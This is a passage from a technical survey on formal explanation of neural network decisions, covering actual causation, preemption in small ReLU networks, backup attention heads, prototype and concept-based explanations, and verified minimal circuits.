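Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, made this property a requirement for methods that score inputs. They call it implementation invariance: two networks with equal outputs everywhere must receive equal scores. Their reason is that such scores divide the credit for an output among the inputs, and this task makes no reference to how the network computes the output. Training can also end in either of two sets of weights that compute the same function, and they consider it undesirable for the scores to depend on which. One of their examples compares

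ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) and ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)),

which are equal for all inputs. At (3,1), two older scoring methods, DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, give the two networks different scores. Their own method, integrated gradients, gives them the same ones. The requirement is still current, and *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) proves it for a newer method. But a method that meets it must treat preemption and overdetermination alike whenever the two networks compute the same function.

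Modeling causal structure among the inputs does not remove this limit. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) computes Halpern's actual causes for networks whose inputs affect one another. In its case study of a US food assistance program, ignoring these effects more than doubled the median number of reported causes, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious under its causal model. The method can detect preemption among the inputs, but it treats the network as a single function, so replacing the network with another that computes the same function would leave every cause unchanged.

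### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

The standard example of preemption comes from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it otherwise. Chockler and Halpern describe the case with five yes-or-no variables: ST and BT for the two throws, SH and BH for the two hits, and BS for the bottle shattering. The equations are

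SH = ST

BH = BT and not SH

BS = SH or BH.

(A misprint in their paper puts BH on both sides of the second equation.)

Both children throw, so SH is 1, BH is 0 and the bottle shatters. If ST changes to 0, Billy's rock hits instead and the bottle still shatters. But Halpern's 2015 definition also allows us to hold BH at its actual value of 0 while changing ST, and then the bottle survives. Suzy's throw is therefore an actual cause by itself. Billy's throw is not part of any cause, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whatever he does.

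Without SH and BH, the model reduces to BS = (ST or BT). Each throw is then an AXp, and the two throws together are the only CXp and the only actual cause. The same result is correct for a different story, in which both rocks hit at the same moment. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses that story as its example of overdetermination.

### Two networks that compute "x1 or x2"

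The same contrast can occur between two small networks. Each has two inputs that can be 0 or 1 and two hidden units, h1 and h2, and predicts class 1 when h1 + h2 is above 0.5. In the parallel network,

h1 = ReLU(x1) and h2 = ReLU(x2).

In the backup network,

h1 = ReLU(x1) and h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1).

| Input | h1 and h2, parallel | h1 and h2, backup | Class in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
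| (0,1) | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| (1,0) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |

Both networks compute "x1 or x2", so at (1,1) both have the AXps {x1} and {x2} and the CXp {x1,x2}. Internally they differ only at this input, where both hidden units are active in the parallel network but x1 switches h2 off in the backup network.

Halpern's definition can be applied to this difference only if the hidden units are variables in the causal model. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) models a small network this way, with an input that comes from outside the model and a separate equation for each hidden layer. An intervention then overwrites a unit's value while the network runs.

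In the parallel network, setting x1 to 0 leaves h2 at 1, and holding any hidden unit at its actual value of 1 only keeps the class at 1. The same is true of x2. Both inputs have to change, so the only cause made up of inputs is the pair {x1,x2}. In the backup network, setting x1 to 0 while holding h2 at its actual value of 0 reduces the sum to 0 and changes the class, so x1 is a cause by itself. Changing x2 has no effect as long as h1 is 1, so x2 is not part of any cause.

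Explaining the sum h1 + h2 instead of the class can distinguish the two networks at the input level, but only by luck. At (1,1) the sum is 2 in the parallel network and 1 in the backup network. If the parallel network had a further layer that cut any sum above 1 down to 1, the two networks would have equal sums on all four inputs. The sum also fails to distinguish the backup network from its mirror image, where h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x2). In both, the sum is the larger of the two inputs, even for fractional inputs between 0 and 1, but at (1,1) the cause is x1 alone in the backup network and x2 alone in the mirror image.

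The same is true of philosophers' "neuron diagrams", which are drawings of cells that fire or stay silent depending on their neighbors. *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (2011), which presents a programming language for such diagrams, notes that two equivalent functions can produce different causes.

### Two remedies that use hidden units

One remedy is to compute AXps over h1 and h2 instead of the inputs. The function is then "h1 + h2 is above 0.5", and the instance is whatever values the hidden units take at (1,1). In the parallel network these are 1 and 1, so {h1} and {h2} are both AXps. In the backup network they are 1 and 0. Holding h1 at 1 guarantees the class, but holding h2 at 0 does not, so {h1} is the only AXp. (Larger networks need practical methods for choosing and testing hidden features.)

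These AXps name hidden units, but a reader may want an explanation in terms of inputs. Beckers's strong sufficiency can provide one. It is defined relative to a set N that contains the output and possibly some variables between the inputs and the output. A set of inputs, at given values, is strongly sufficient along N if it fixes the value of every variable in N, whatever values interventions give to the remaining variables. This guarantee holds as long as no intervention changes the variables in N.

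In the parallel network, x1 = 1 is strongly sufficient along h1 and the output, because it fixes h1 at 1 and the sum is then at least 1 whatever x2 and h2 are. Likewise, x2 = 1 is strongly sufficient along h2 and the output. In the backup network, x1 = 1 is still strongly sufficient along h1 and the output, but x2 = 1 is not strongly sufficient along any route. The route would have to include h2, and x2 = 1 does not fix h2, which is 1 or 0 depending on x1. Adding h1 to the route does not help, because h1 also depends on x1.

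The two other kinds of sufficiency that Beckers defines do not separate the networks by their inputs:

| Sufficient for class 1 at (1,1) | Parallel network | Backup network |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly (all other variables follow their equations) | x1; x2 | x1; x2 |
| Strongly (a chosen route stays undisturbed) | x1 along h1; x2 along h2 | x1 along h1 |
| Directly (interventions may change all other variables) | no set of inputs | no set of inputs |

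Weak sufficiency is too permissive because x2 = 1 leads to class 1 in the backup network by one path or the other. Direct sufficiency is too strict because an intervention could set both hidden units to 0.

This use of strong sufficiency extends Beckers's paper, whose causal models contain only a classifier's inputs and its output. In those models, the variables along a route are other inputs, such as savings that grow with an applicant's income. The definition applies unchanged to hidden units, but his theorem that all three kinds of sufficiency coincide when inputs are independent does not, because hidden units depend on the inputs.

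### When the function is enough

A defender of AXps and CXps can reply that people affected by a decision have no use for hidden units. The bank example from Urbaniak and colleagues is a good test of this reply because it has the same structure as the backup network. The bank checks men's credit and rejects women outright. Let x1 = 1 mean that the applicant is a woman, x2 = 1 that she has bad credit, and class 1 that the bank rejects her. Then h1 is the outright rejection and h2 is a failed credit check. Alice, a woman with bad credit, is the instance (1,1). A bank built like the parallel network would check everyone's credit and also reject every woman, so it would make the same decision as the first bank for every applicant.

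The reply succeeds for two purposes. If Alice wants to know what would have changed the outcome, the CXp {gender, credit} is the right answer at both banks. If an auditor wants to know whether the bank's rule is biased, the AXp {gender} shows that it is, by Darwiche and Hirth's result that a classifier is biased if any AXp contains a protected feature. Neither person needs access to the bank's internal procedure, which outsiders often lack. Both answers remain correct if the bank retrains or compresses its model without changing the function it computes.

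Input-level explanation is weaker when the dispute is about what happened to Alice. The bank could tell her that it rejected her for bad credit, even though it never looked at her credit. No input-level proof can refute this, because {credit} is a correct AXp. If she complains that a man with the same record would have received the loan, it doesn't matter that the bank never checked her credit, because it would have rejected him too. But if she complains that the bank gave a false reason, the outcome depends on how the bank actually reached its decision.

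Knowing the mechanism can also make an answer worse. For a man with bad credit, the instance (0,1), the only AXp and the only CXp are {credit}, which is the reason most people would give. But in the backup network, setting x1 to 1 while holding h1 at 0 brings both hidden units to 0, so under Halpern's definition his being a man is also a cause of his rejection. Being a man exposed him to the credit check, but the bank would also have rejected him as a woman. Here h2 depends on x1 and the class depends on h2, but the class does not depend on x1. Mueller discusses such broken chains using another of Hall's cases, in which a hiker survives a falling boulder by ducking, but would also have survived if it had never fallen. He expects such chains to be common in neural networks and advises researchers to read each link in a causal graph as purely local.

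### Editing and damaging a network

Someone who changes the network itself cannot rely on the function alone. Suppose the bank's developers want to end the discrimination and delete h1. A third design shows how much depends on the wiring. In the sequential network, h2 = ReLU(x2 − h1), so the backup responds to the unit h1 instead of the input x1. This is closer to Hall's equations, where BH depends on SH. It corresponds to a bank that checks the credit of anyone it has not already rejected. All three networks compute the same function until h1 disappears:

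| Applicant | Class before | Parallel, without h1 | Backup, without h1 | Sequential, without h1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, good credit (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Man, bad credit (0,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Woman, good credit (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Woman, bad credit (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

After the edit, a bank using the parallel or sequential network judges everyone by credit. In the backup network, the credit check still skips women, so the bank now accepts every woman and rejects men with bad credit. The developers could not have predicted this from any input-level explanation of the original decisions.

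Identifying the input-level cause is also not enough to predict how damage to the network affects the decision. At (1,1), x1 alone is the input-level cause under Halpern's definition in both the backup and the sequential network, and {h1} is the only AXp and the only CXp over hidden units in both. Yet deleting h1 changes Alice's decision in the backup network but not in the sequential one, where h2 changes in response. A CXp over hidden units does not capture this difference because it holds h2 fixed. Predicting the effect of damage therefore requires the equations that connect the hidden units, as well as the function from those units to the class.

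Trained language models show this kind of reaction. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-2-small on sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Earlier research found three attention heads (components that carry information between words) that help write the correct name, and eight backup heads. Removing the first three lowers the model's margin in favor of the correct name by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

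A backup of this kind is hard to find in advance. Suppose the sequential network had an additional unit that always outputs 0 and feeds into the sum just as h2 does. At (1,1) both h2 and this unit output 0, and removing either changes nothing. h2 becomes active only after h1 is removed, while the other unit stays at 0. Gong and colleagues prove more generally that a dormant backup and an irrelevant unit can have the same activation, the same derivative and the same effect when removed alone.

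Their method removes the primary heads first, then ranks every other head by how much the effect of removing it has grown. This ranking scored 0.941 at identifying the known backups, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also removed the primary heads while holding the heads the method had identified at their intact-model outputs, and the margin fell sharply. Freezing those heads is the same operation as holding h2 at 0 in Halpern's definition.

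Mueller classifies backup heads as preemption and says that removing components one at a time would reveal the primary component but miss the backup. This is true of the backup network, but in the sequential network removing components one at a time reveals neither. The small drop from 2.57 suggests that real primary heads can be nearly as hard to notice. Mueller also suggests that missed causes may partly explain an earlier finding that the components with the largest causal effects are not the best places to edit a model.

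Whether these heads are a case of preemption is now disputed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the heads already oppose each other in the intact model through a standing coupling, and it identifies seven heads in the same circuit as counterweights. On this account, removing the primary heads disturbs an existing balance rather than activating a backup, which fits Hall's story less well. There is even less evidence for overdetermination. In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case in a large language model of several components that are all active and truly redundant. He notes that components' effects usually add up, so removing one measurably changes the output.

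### The choice of internal variables

Both remedies depend on which internal variables the causal model contains. If the model of the backup network leaves out h2 and computes the class directly from h1, x1 and x2, h2 cannot be held at 0 when x1 changes. The only cause made up of inputs is then the pair {x1,x2}, as in the parallel network.

Redescribing the same hidden layer can have a similar effect. We can replace h1 and h2 with their sum s and difference d, which together carry the same information. The class depends only on s, so {s} is the only AXp over the hidden variables in both networks, and {x1,x2} is the only input-level cause in both. The change also reverses the results for strong sufficiency. In the backup network, s is the larger of the two inputs, so x2 = 1 fixes s at 1 and is now strongly sufficient along s and the output. In the parallel network, s can still be 1 or 2 when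 x2 is 1, so x2 = 1 is no longer strongly sufficient.

In a network with two hidden units, h1 and h2 seem the natural variables, but researchers disagree about which variables to use in large networks. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several candidates: single neurons, which often respond to unrelated concepts; directions in activation space, such as s and d; and the elements of a dictionary that a second network learns from the activations. Agreement on the variables would not settle every case, because whether a case counts as preemption or overdetermination also depends on the theory of causation. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) defines overdetermination relative to such a theory and gives an example in which Halpern and Pearl's theory distinguishes the two in an anomalous way.

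## Explaining a decision by hidden features and concepts

An AXp for a photograph can contain hundreds of pixels, and a reader can rarely work out from such a list what the network recognized. The decision can instead be explained by quantities inside the network, such as the hidden units that distinguished the parallel network from the backup network. The explainer cuts the network at one layer. The part before the cut, the encoder f, turns an input into hidden values, and the part after it, the head g, turns these values into a class. Since the head is also a classifier, it has its own AXps and CXps at the instance f(v).

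### Which hidden values are possible

An explainer can let inputs vary independently, but hidden values all depend on the same inputs and therefore on one another. Suppose the example network first computes two hidden units,

u = x1 + x2 and w = x1 + x3 + x4,

and predicts class 1 when u + w is above 1.5. This is the same function as before. At (0,0,0,0), both units are 0 and the class is 0. The explanations of that decision depend on which values the free units may take:

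| Values allowed for the free units | AXp | CXps |
|---|---|---|
| anything in the unit's own range (u from 0 to 2, w from 0 to 3) | {u,w} | {u}, {w} |
| only combinations that some input produces | {w} | {w} |
| the actual value or 0 ("present" or "erased") | the empty set | none |

{w} is not sufficient in the first row because the class changes if w stays at 0 and u rises to 2. But w is 0 only if inputs 1, 3 and 4 are all 0, and u is then at most 1. So no input produces both w = 0 and u = 2, and {w} is sufficient in the second row. Erasing a unit sets it to 0, which changes nothing at this instance.

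As with impossible inputs, allowing impossible combinations does not weaken the guarantee of an AXp, but it can produce false CXps. For example, the first row lists {u} as a CXp, although no input changes the class by changing u alone. Erasure gives the weakest guarantee because it covers only edited versions of one instance's hidden values, not other inputs.

### Similarity to prototypes

ProtoPNet, an image classifier from 2019, bases its decisions on comparisons with training images. Its encoder represents an image as a grid of patches, each a vector. During training, the network selects prototypes, which are patches typical of a class. For a new image, it computes how similar each prototype is to its best-matching patch, then scores each class by a weighted sum of these similarities, using different weights for each class. It presents the most similar prototypes as its explanation.

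Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, show that these explanations can fail to guarantee the class. Their invented example distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins:

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| emperor neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
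| royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| royal crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

Royal wins by 115 to 47. An explanation with only the top prototype is "royal beak, 8", which also implies that no other similarity exceeds 8. Another image with similarities of 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2 fits the same explanation, but emperor wins by 137 to 115.

An abductive latent explanation is a set of facts about the hidden representation such that every input satisfying them gets the same class. In the penguin example, adding the neck patch's similarity of 3 to the explanation is enough to guarantee the class. The remaining similarities can then be at most 3, so royal scores 95 against 81 even in the worst case. The neck patch is evidence for the wrong class, but it belongs in the explanation because its value limits all the lower-ranked similarities. The top-k algorithm builds an explanation by adding prototypes from most to least similar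 until the class is certain.

A more detailed version uses distances between individual patches and prototypes. It relies on the triangle inequality, which for a patch z and prototypes p and q states that

|d(z,p) − d(p,q)| ≤ d(z,q) ≤ d(z,p) + d(p,q).

If a patch is at distance 1 from prototype p, and prototype q is at distance 5 from p, then the patch is between 4 and 6 from q. ProtoPNet's similarity falls as distance grows, so these limits also bound the patch's similarity to q. Knowing the patch's distance to one prototype therefore restricts its similarities to all the others.

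Soria and colleagues also propose a method based on spheres. A patch with known distances to two prototypes lies where two spheres intersect, and a smaller ball contains that intersection. If the prototypes are 6 apart and the patch is 5 from each, that ball has radius 4. Adding the distance to another prototype can shrink the ball but never enlarge it.

To check a candidate explanation, the program takes each rival class and sets every similarity to the end of its interval that most favors that rival. If the predicted class still outscores every rival, the explanation is sufficient, as Soria and colleagues prove. The guarantee extends to actual images because the intervals contain the similarities of every image that satisfies the explanation. Because the class scores are weighted sums, the check needs only arithmetic and avoids the solver calls that make pixel-level AXps slow.

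The distance-based algorithm adds patch-prototype pairs until the check succeeds, then tries to remove them one at a time. Soria and colleagues call the result subset-minimal, but it is minimal only relative to the bounds on the similarities. These bounds can allow combinations of similarities that no image produces, so a pair may remain only because it rules out such a combination.

They trained one network on each of seven data sets, starting with ten prototypes per class. These are the average explanation lengths for correct and incorrect predictions:

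| Data set | Patches per image | Prototypes in top-k: correct | incorrect | Pairs with triangle inequality: correct | incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 16 | 8.8 | – | 6.2 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 36.9 | 61.9 | 6.6 | 19.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 867.6 | 940.8 | 276.7 | 394.3 |
| Oxford Flowers | 16 | 193.6 | 525.5 | 394.8 | 973.5 |
| Oxford Pet | 49 | 67.9 | 122.8 | 748.9 | 18,130 |
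| Stanford Cars | 49 | 12.3 | 140.6 | 992.1 | 31,634 |
| CUB200 (birds) | 49 | 217.0 | 352.0 | 670.9 | 98,000 |

The sphere method exceeded its two-day limit on the four data sets with larger images. On the other three, it gave longer explanations than the triangle inequality did, for example 675 pairs compared with 6.2 on MNIST.

ProtoPNet users typically see about ten prototypes, and on every data set except MNIST the average top-k explanation needed more. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all the original explanations for these networks are misleading. The averages do not establish this, because correct predictions on Stanford Cars needed only 12.3 prototypes on average, and many may have needed ten or fewer. Also, a failed check shows that some combination of similarities would change the class, but there may be no image with that combination.

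Explanations of incorrect predictions were much longer, which suggests that length could serve as a warning sign of an error. For birds and pets, they contained every possible pair, so they fixed the whole comparison between the image and the prototypes. The paper reports the same for flowers, but its average of 973.5 pairs is far too low for that to be true. Soria and colleagues concede that explanations of this size are hard for people to use, but they see the size as a finding about prototype networks, which need many more components to justify a decision than their usual explanations suggest.

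### Concepts as directions

In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) explain decisions with concepts that, unlike prototypes, have names, such as "taxi" and "wheel". They represent each concept as a direction in the space of hidden values and obtain these directions from CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared vector space. For "wheel", they run about 70 captions such as "a photo of a wheel" through CLIP's text encoder and average the results, so they need no images labeled with concepts. One linear map translates the classifier's hidden values into CLIP's space, and another translates them back.

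The strength of a concept is the cosine of the angle between the image's vector and the concept's direction. It can be negative, so an explanation may contain "flight (−)". Ideally, erasing a concept sets its strength to 0 and leaves all other strengths unchanged. Canizales and colleagues compare three methods:

- Ortho, their own method, finds the vector closest to the original that has a dot product of 0 with every erased direction and the original dot product with every other concept.
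- SPLiCE rewrites the vector as a weighted sum of a few concept directions and drops the erased ones.
- LEACE uses training data to find a transformation after which no linear classifier can detect the concept, while changing the vectors as little as possible.

Ortho has an exact formula. If z is the original vector, C the matrix whose columns are the concept directions, and t the list of desired dot products, the new vector is

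r = z − C(CᵀC)⁺(Cᵀz − t),

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which also works if the concept directions are not independent.

A set of concepts is sufficient if the class stays the same no matter which of the other concepts the program erases. A concept AXp is a minimal sufficient set, and a concept CXp is a minimal set whose erasure changes the class.

### Replacing an exponential check with one forward pass

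With 300 concepts, testing whether a set of ten is sufficient means considering 2²⁹⁰ ways to erase the others. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the head is monotonic, meaning that if the class stays the same after some erasures, restoring any erased concept does not change it. The program then needs only one forward pass through the head, with all the other concepts erased. If the class stays the same, the set is sufficient, because every other case results from restoring concepts one at a time, which by assumption does not change the class.

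The proof is correct, but the assumption is false for the networks Canizales and colleagues tested. They took the 50 most widely shared explanations for each of ten groups of images, chose five images per explanation, and restored ten random concepts one by one, using Ortho. Eight groups had enough images to test the concept AXps. The class stayed the same in 52.5% of checks for the worst group and 99.1% for the best. They say that the property holds for the great majority of nearby cases, but 52.5% is barely a majority. Each failure also shows that the supposed concept AXp is not sufficient for that image. The program establishes exactly that the class stays the same when all the other concepts are absent, but how often it does so when some of them are present was only measured.

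Canizales and colleagues also prove that the one-pass check correctly identifies concept CXps without monotonicity. If erasing some members of a CXp changes the class, those members must be the whole set, since otherwise a smaller set would have been enough. But this argument requires ruling out every smaller set, and their shrinking procedure tries removing only one concept at a time. Without monotonicity, the procedure can miss a smaller set, as it can for δ-relevant sets, so the theorem does not guarantee that every concept CXp the program returns is minimal.

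Three algorithms search for explanations. NaiveEnum tests all sets of up to two concepts. XpEnum adapts the enumeration loop based on hitting sets and runs for at most 250 rounds per image. XpSatEnum takes explanations found for some images and tests them on the others in the same group, such as all correctly classified cars, which helps find explanations that many images share.

### Results on five classifiers

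Canizales and colleagues tested CLIP used directly as a classifier, two versions of ResNet18 and two of VGG19. The data sets were RIVAL10, with ten classes of animals and objects, and EuroSAT, with satellite images of ten types of land. The vocabularies contained 150 to 300 concepts. These are some of the most widely shared explanations for correctly classified images, with the percentage of images to which each applies:

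| Model and class | Concept AXp (Ortho) | Concept CXp (method) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, frog | reptile (+), 94% | reptile (+), 99% (SPLiCE) |
| ResNet18, car | flight (−), 88% | wheel (+) and barrier (−), 89% (LEACE) |
| VGG19, cat | milk (+), 57% | agricultural (−), 35% (LEACE) |
| ResNet18, annual crop | plate (+), 99% | brown (+), 100% (Ortho) |
| VGG19, annual crop | modest (+), 96% | beach (+), 92% (LEACE) |

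Some images had thousands of explanations, but in the four groups that Canizales and colleagues examined most closely, five or fewer explanations covered every image with at least one erasure method. Short explanations usually applied to more images than long ones. The most common explanations tended to stay the same when the researchers split a group of images in two.

The erasure method considerably changes the explanation. For cars, {civic} is a concept CXp for 88% of images with LEACE and 47% with SPLiCE. With Ortho, the most common concept CXp contains six concepts and applies to only 19% of images. A report of a concept explanation should therefore include the erasure method, just as a distance-restricted explanation should include its radius.

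The method is fast enough for networks that are far too large for computing exact pixel-level AXps. XpEnum with Ortho or SPLiCE took 5 to 10 minutes for 700 images. LEACE must compute a new transformation for each set of erased concepts, so XpEnum with LEACE often exceeded the ten-hour limit before finding any concept AXps.

Canizales and colleagues suggest that irrelevant concepts can reveal spurious reasoning in a model. This may be true of some explanations, but VGG19 seems unlikely to recognize farmland by "modest" or "jacket". These concepts could instead come from an error in the translation to CLIP. Such an error would also recur across images, so a stable explanation does not show that the model uses the concepts in it.

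### Checking a concept explanation

Erasing one concept can disturb others because concept directions overlap. Suppose "wheel" has the direction (1,0), "road" has (0.6,0.8), and an image's vector is (1,1). Removing the wheel component leaves (0,1), which lowers the dot product with "road" from 1.4 to 0.8. Ortho instead returns (0,1.75), which keeps the dot product at 1.4. But this vector is longer than the original, so the strength of "road", measured as a cosine, still falls from 0.99 to 0.80.

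A separate detector can show whether an erasure worked. Canizales and colleagues trained linear detectors on the classifier's hidden values, using images with and without a concept. In one test on images with wheels, the average wheel score was 0.92 before any erasure. After they erased "wheels" in CLIP's space and translated the result back, it was still 0.79. Erasing "ears", which the images did not contain, lowered the wheel score to 0.84. Erasing "wheels" therefore left most of the wheel signal in place, and erasing an unrelated concept caused a drop more than half as large.

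Translating hidden values to CLIP's space and back introduces errors, which can be seen by making the round trip without erasing anything. For VGG19, this reduced the detector score for "horns" from 0.99 to 0.44 and raised the score for "wings" from almost 0 to 0.33. The changes were smaller for ResNet18, where "horns" fell from 0.77 to 0.65. VGG19 probably does worse because its 4,096 hidden values pass through a space with only 512 dimensions. An explainer should also check that the round trip doesn't change the class. SPLiCE often failed a similar test on VGG19 because rebuilding the vector changed the class before any concept was removed, so the researchers stopped using it for that network.

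A vocabulary may also lack something the network relies on. Canizales and colleagues test for this by erasing every concept at once. If the class stays the same, the decision depends on something outside the vocabulary. With 150 concepts, the class changed for at least 75% of images in CLIP under all three erasure methods, which leaves up to a quarter that the vocabulary cannot explain. The experiments, and therefore the coverage figures, exclude these images. A change of class is only weak evidence that the vocabulary is adequate, because erasing 300 directions can remove more than half the dimensions of CLIP's space, which might change the class regardless of which concepts the directions represent. Erasing the same number of random directions would be a useful comparison.

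Finally, the erased state may not correspond to any real image. Canizales and colleagues used an image generator to remove the objects named in several concept CXps, for example replacing the sea under a ship with dirt or grass. The network still assigned 96% of the edited images to their original class. The removed concepts were still present in the hidden values, probably because the encoder infers them from the rest of the picture. A concept CXp of {sea, freight} therefore means that removing these two directions changes the head's output, but it does not imply that the network would fail to recognize a ship on land.

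### Minimal circuits with proofs

Researchers who study a network's internals face a similar problem when they look for circuits, sets of components that produce a particular behavior. They test a circuit by patching, which means replacing the outputs of all other components, often with 0 or an average, and comparing the result with the full network's. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a verifier to prove that a circuit's output scores stay within a tolerance δ of the full network's over a continuous range of cases. Unlike an AXp, this does not guarantee the same class unless that class leads every rival by more than 2δ.

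They define two kinds of guarantee. Let f_G be the full network and f_C the circuit, with α standing for the outputs of the other components. A circuit is input-robust if

‖f_C(z | α) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z near the sample inputs,

with α fixed. It is patching-robust if

‖f_C(x | α) − f_G(x)‖ ≤ δ for every α that some input in a chosen region produces,

with x being any of the sample inputs. Patching robustness avoids relying on an arbitrary value such as 0. The circuit and the other components may still receive values from different inputs, however, so the combined state may be one that no single input produces.

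To prove either property, Hadad and colleagues join the full network and a copy restricted to the circuit into one larger network. The verifier then checks whether the two sets of scores can differ by more than δ. They tested small vision networks from the verification literature, with single neurons as components for MNIST and convolutional filters for the other data sets. These are the results for input robustness, averaged over 100 circuits per method and data set:

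| Data set | Components, found by sampling | Share of these that are robust | Components, found with proofs | Time with proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

Sampling took less than a second, but most of the circuits it found failed somewhere in the surrounding region. Adding an average of one to three components was enough for a guarantee. For patching robustness, only 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zero or average values passed the check. The proven circuits were about the same size, but finding one for CIFAR-10 took 90 minutes.

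Deleting components one at a time can also miss a smaller circuit, because adding components to a working circuit can break it. Suppose three components output x2, x1 and x1, and the network combines them with exclusive-or. The two copies of x1 cancel, so the result is x2. Removing any one component changes the function, but removing both copies of x1 does not. The deletion algorithm therefore keeps all three components, although the one that outputs x2 is enough.

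Hadad and colleagues prove that the deletion algorithm returns a subset-minimal circuit if faithfulness is monotonic. They also show that faithfulness is monotonic if the circuit satisfies both kinds of robustness, the patching region contains the input region, and every mixture of hidden values from different inputs is also produced by some single input. The last requirement is strong. The hidden units u and w violate it, since different inputs produce u = 2 and w = 0 but no input produces both. Without monotonicity, the proof that a circuit is robust still holds, but the circuit may be larger than necessary.

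The counterparts of CXps are blocking sets, which are sets of components whose removal breaks every circuit. Under monotonicity, hitting sets of these blocking sets give a lower bound on circuit size, just as hitting sets of CXps do for the size of AXps. Hadad and colleagues searched for blocking sets of up to three components. Some circuits from the deletion algorithm matched the resulting bound, which proves them minimum-size if monotonicity holds. All of these proofs depend on the verifier, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers are still limited for state-of-the-art models.
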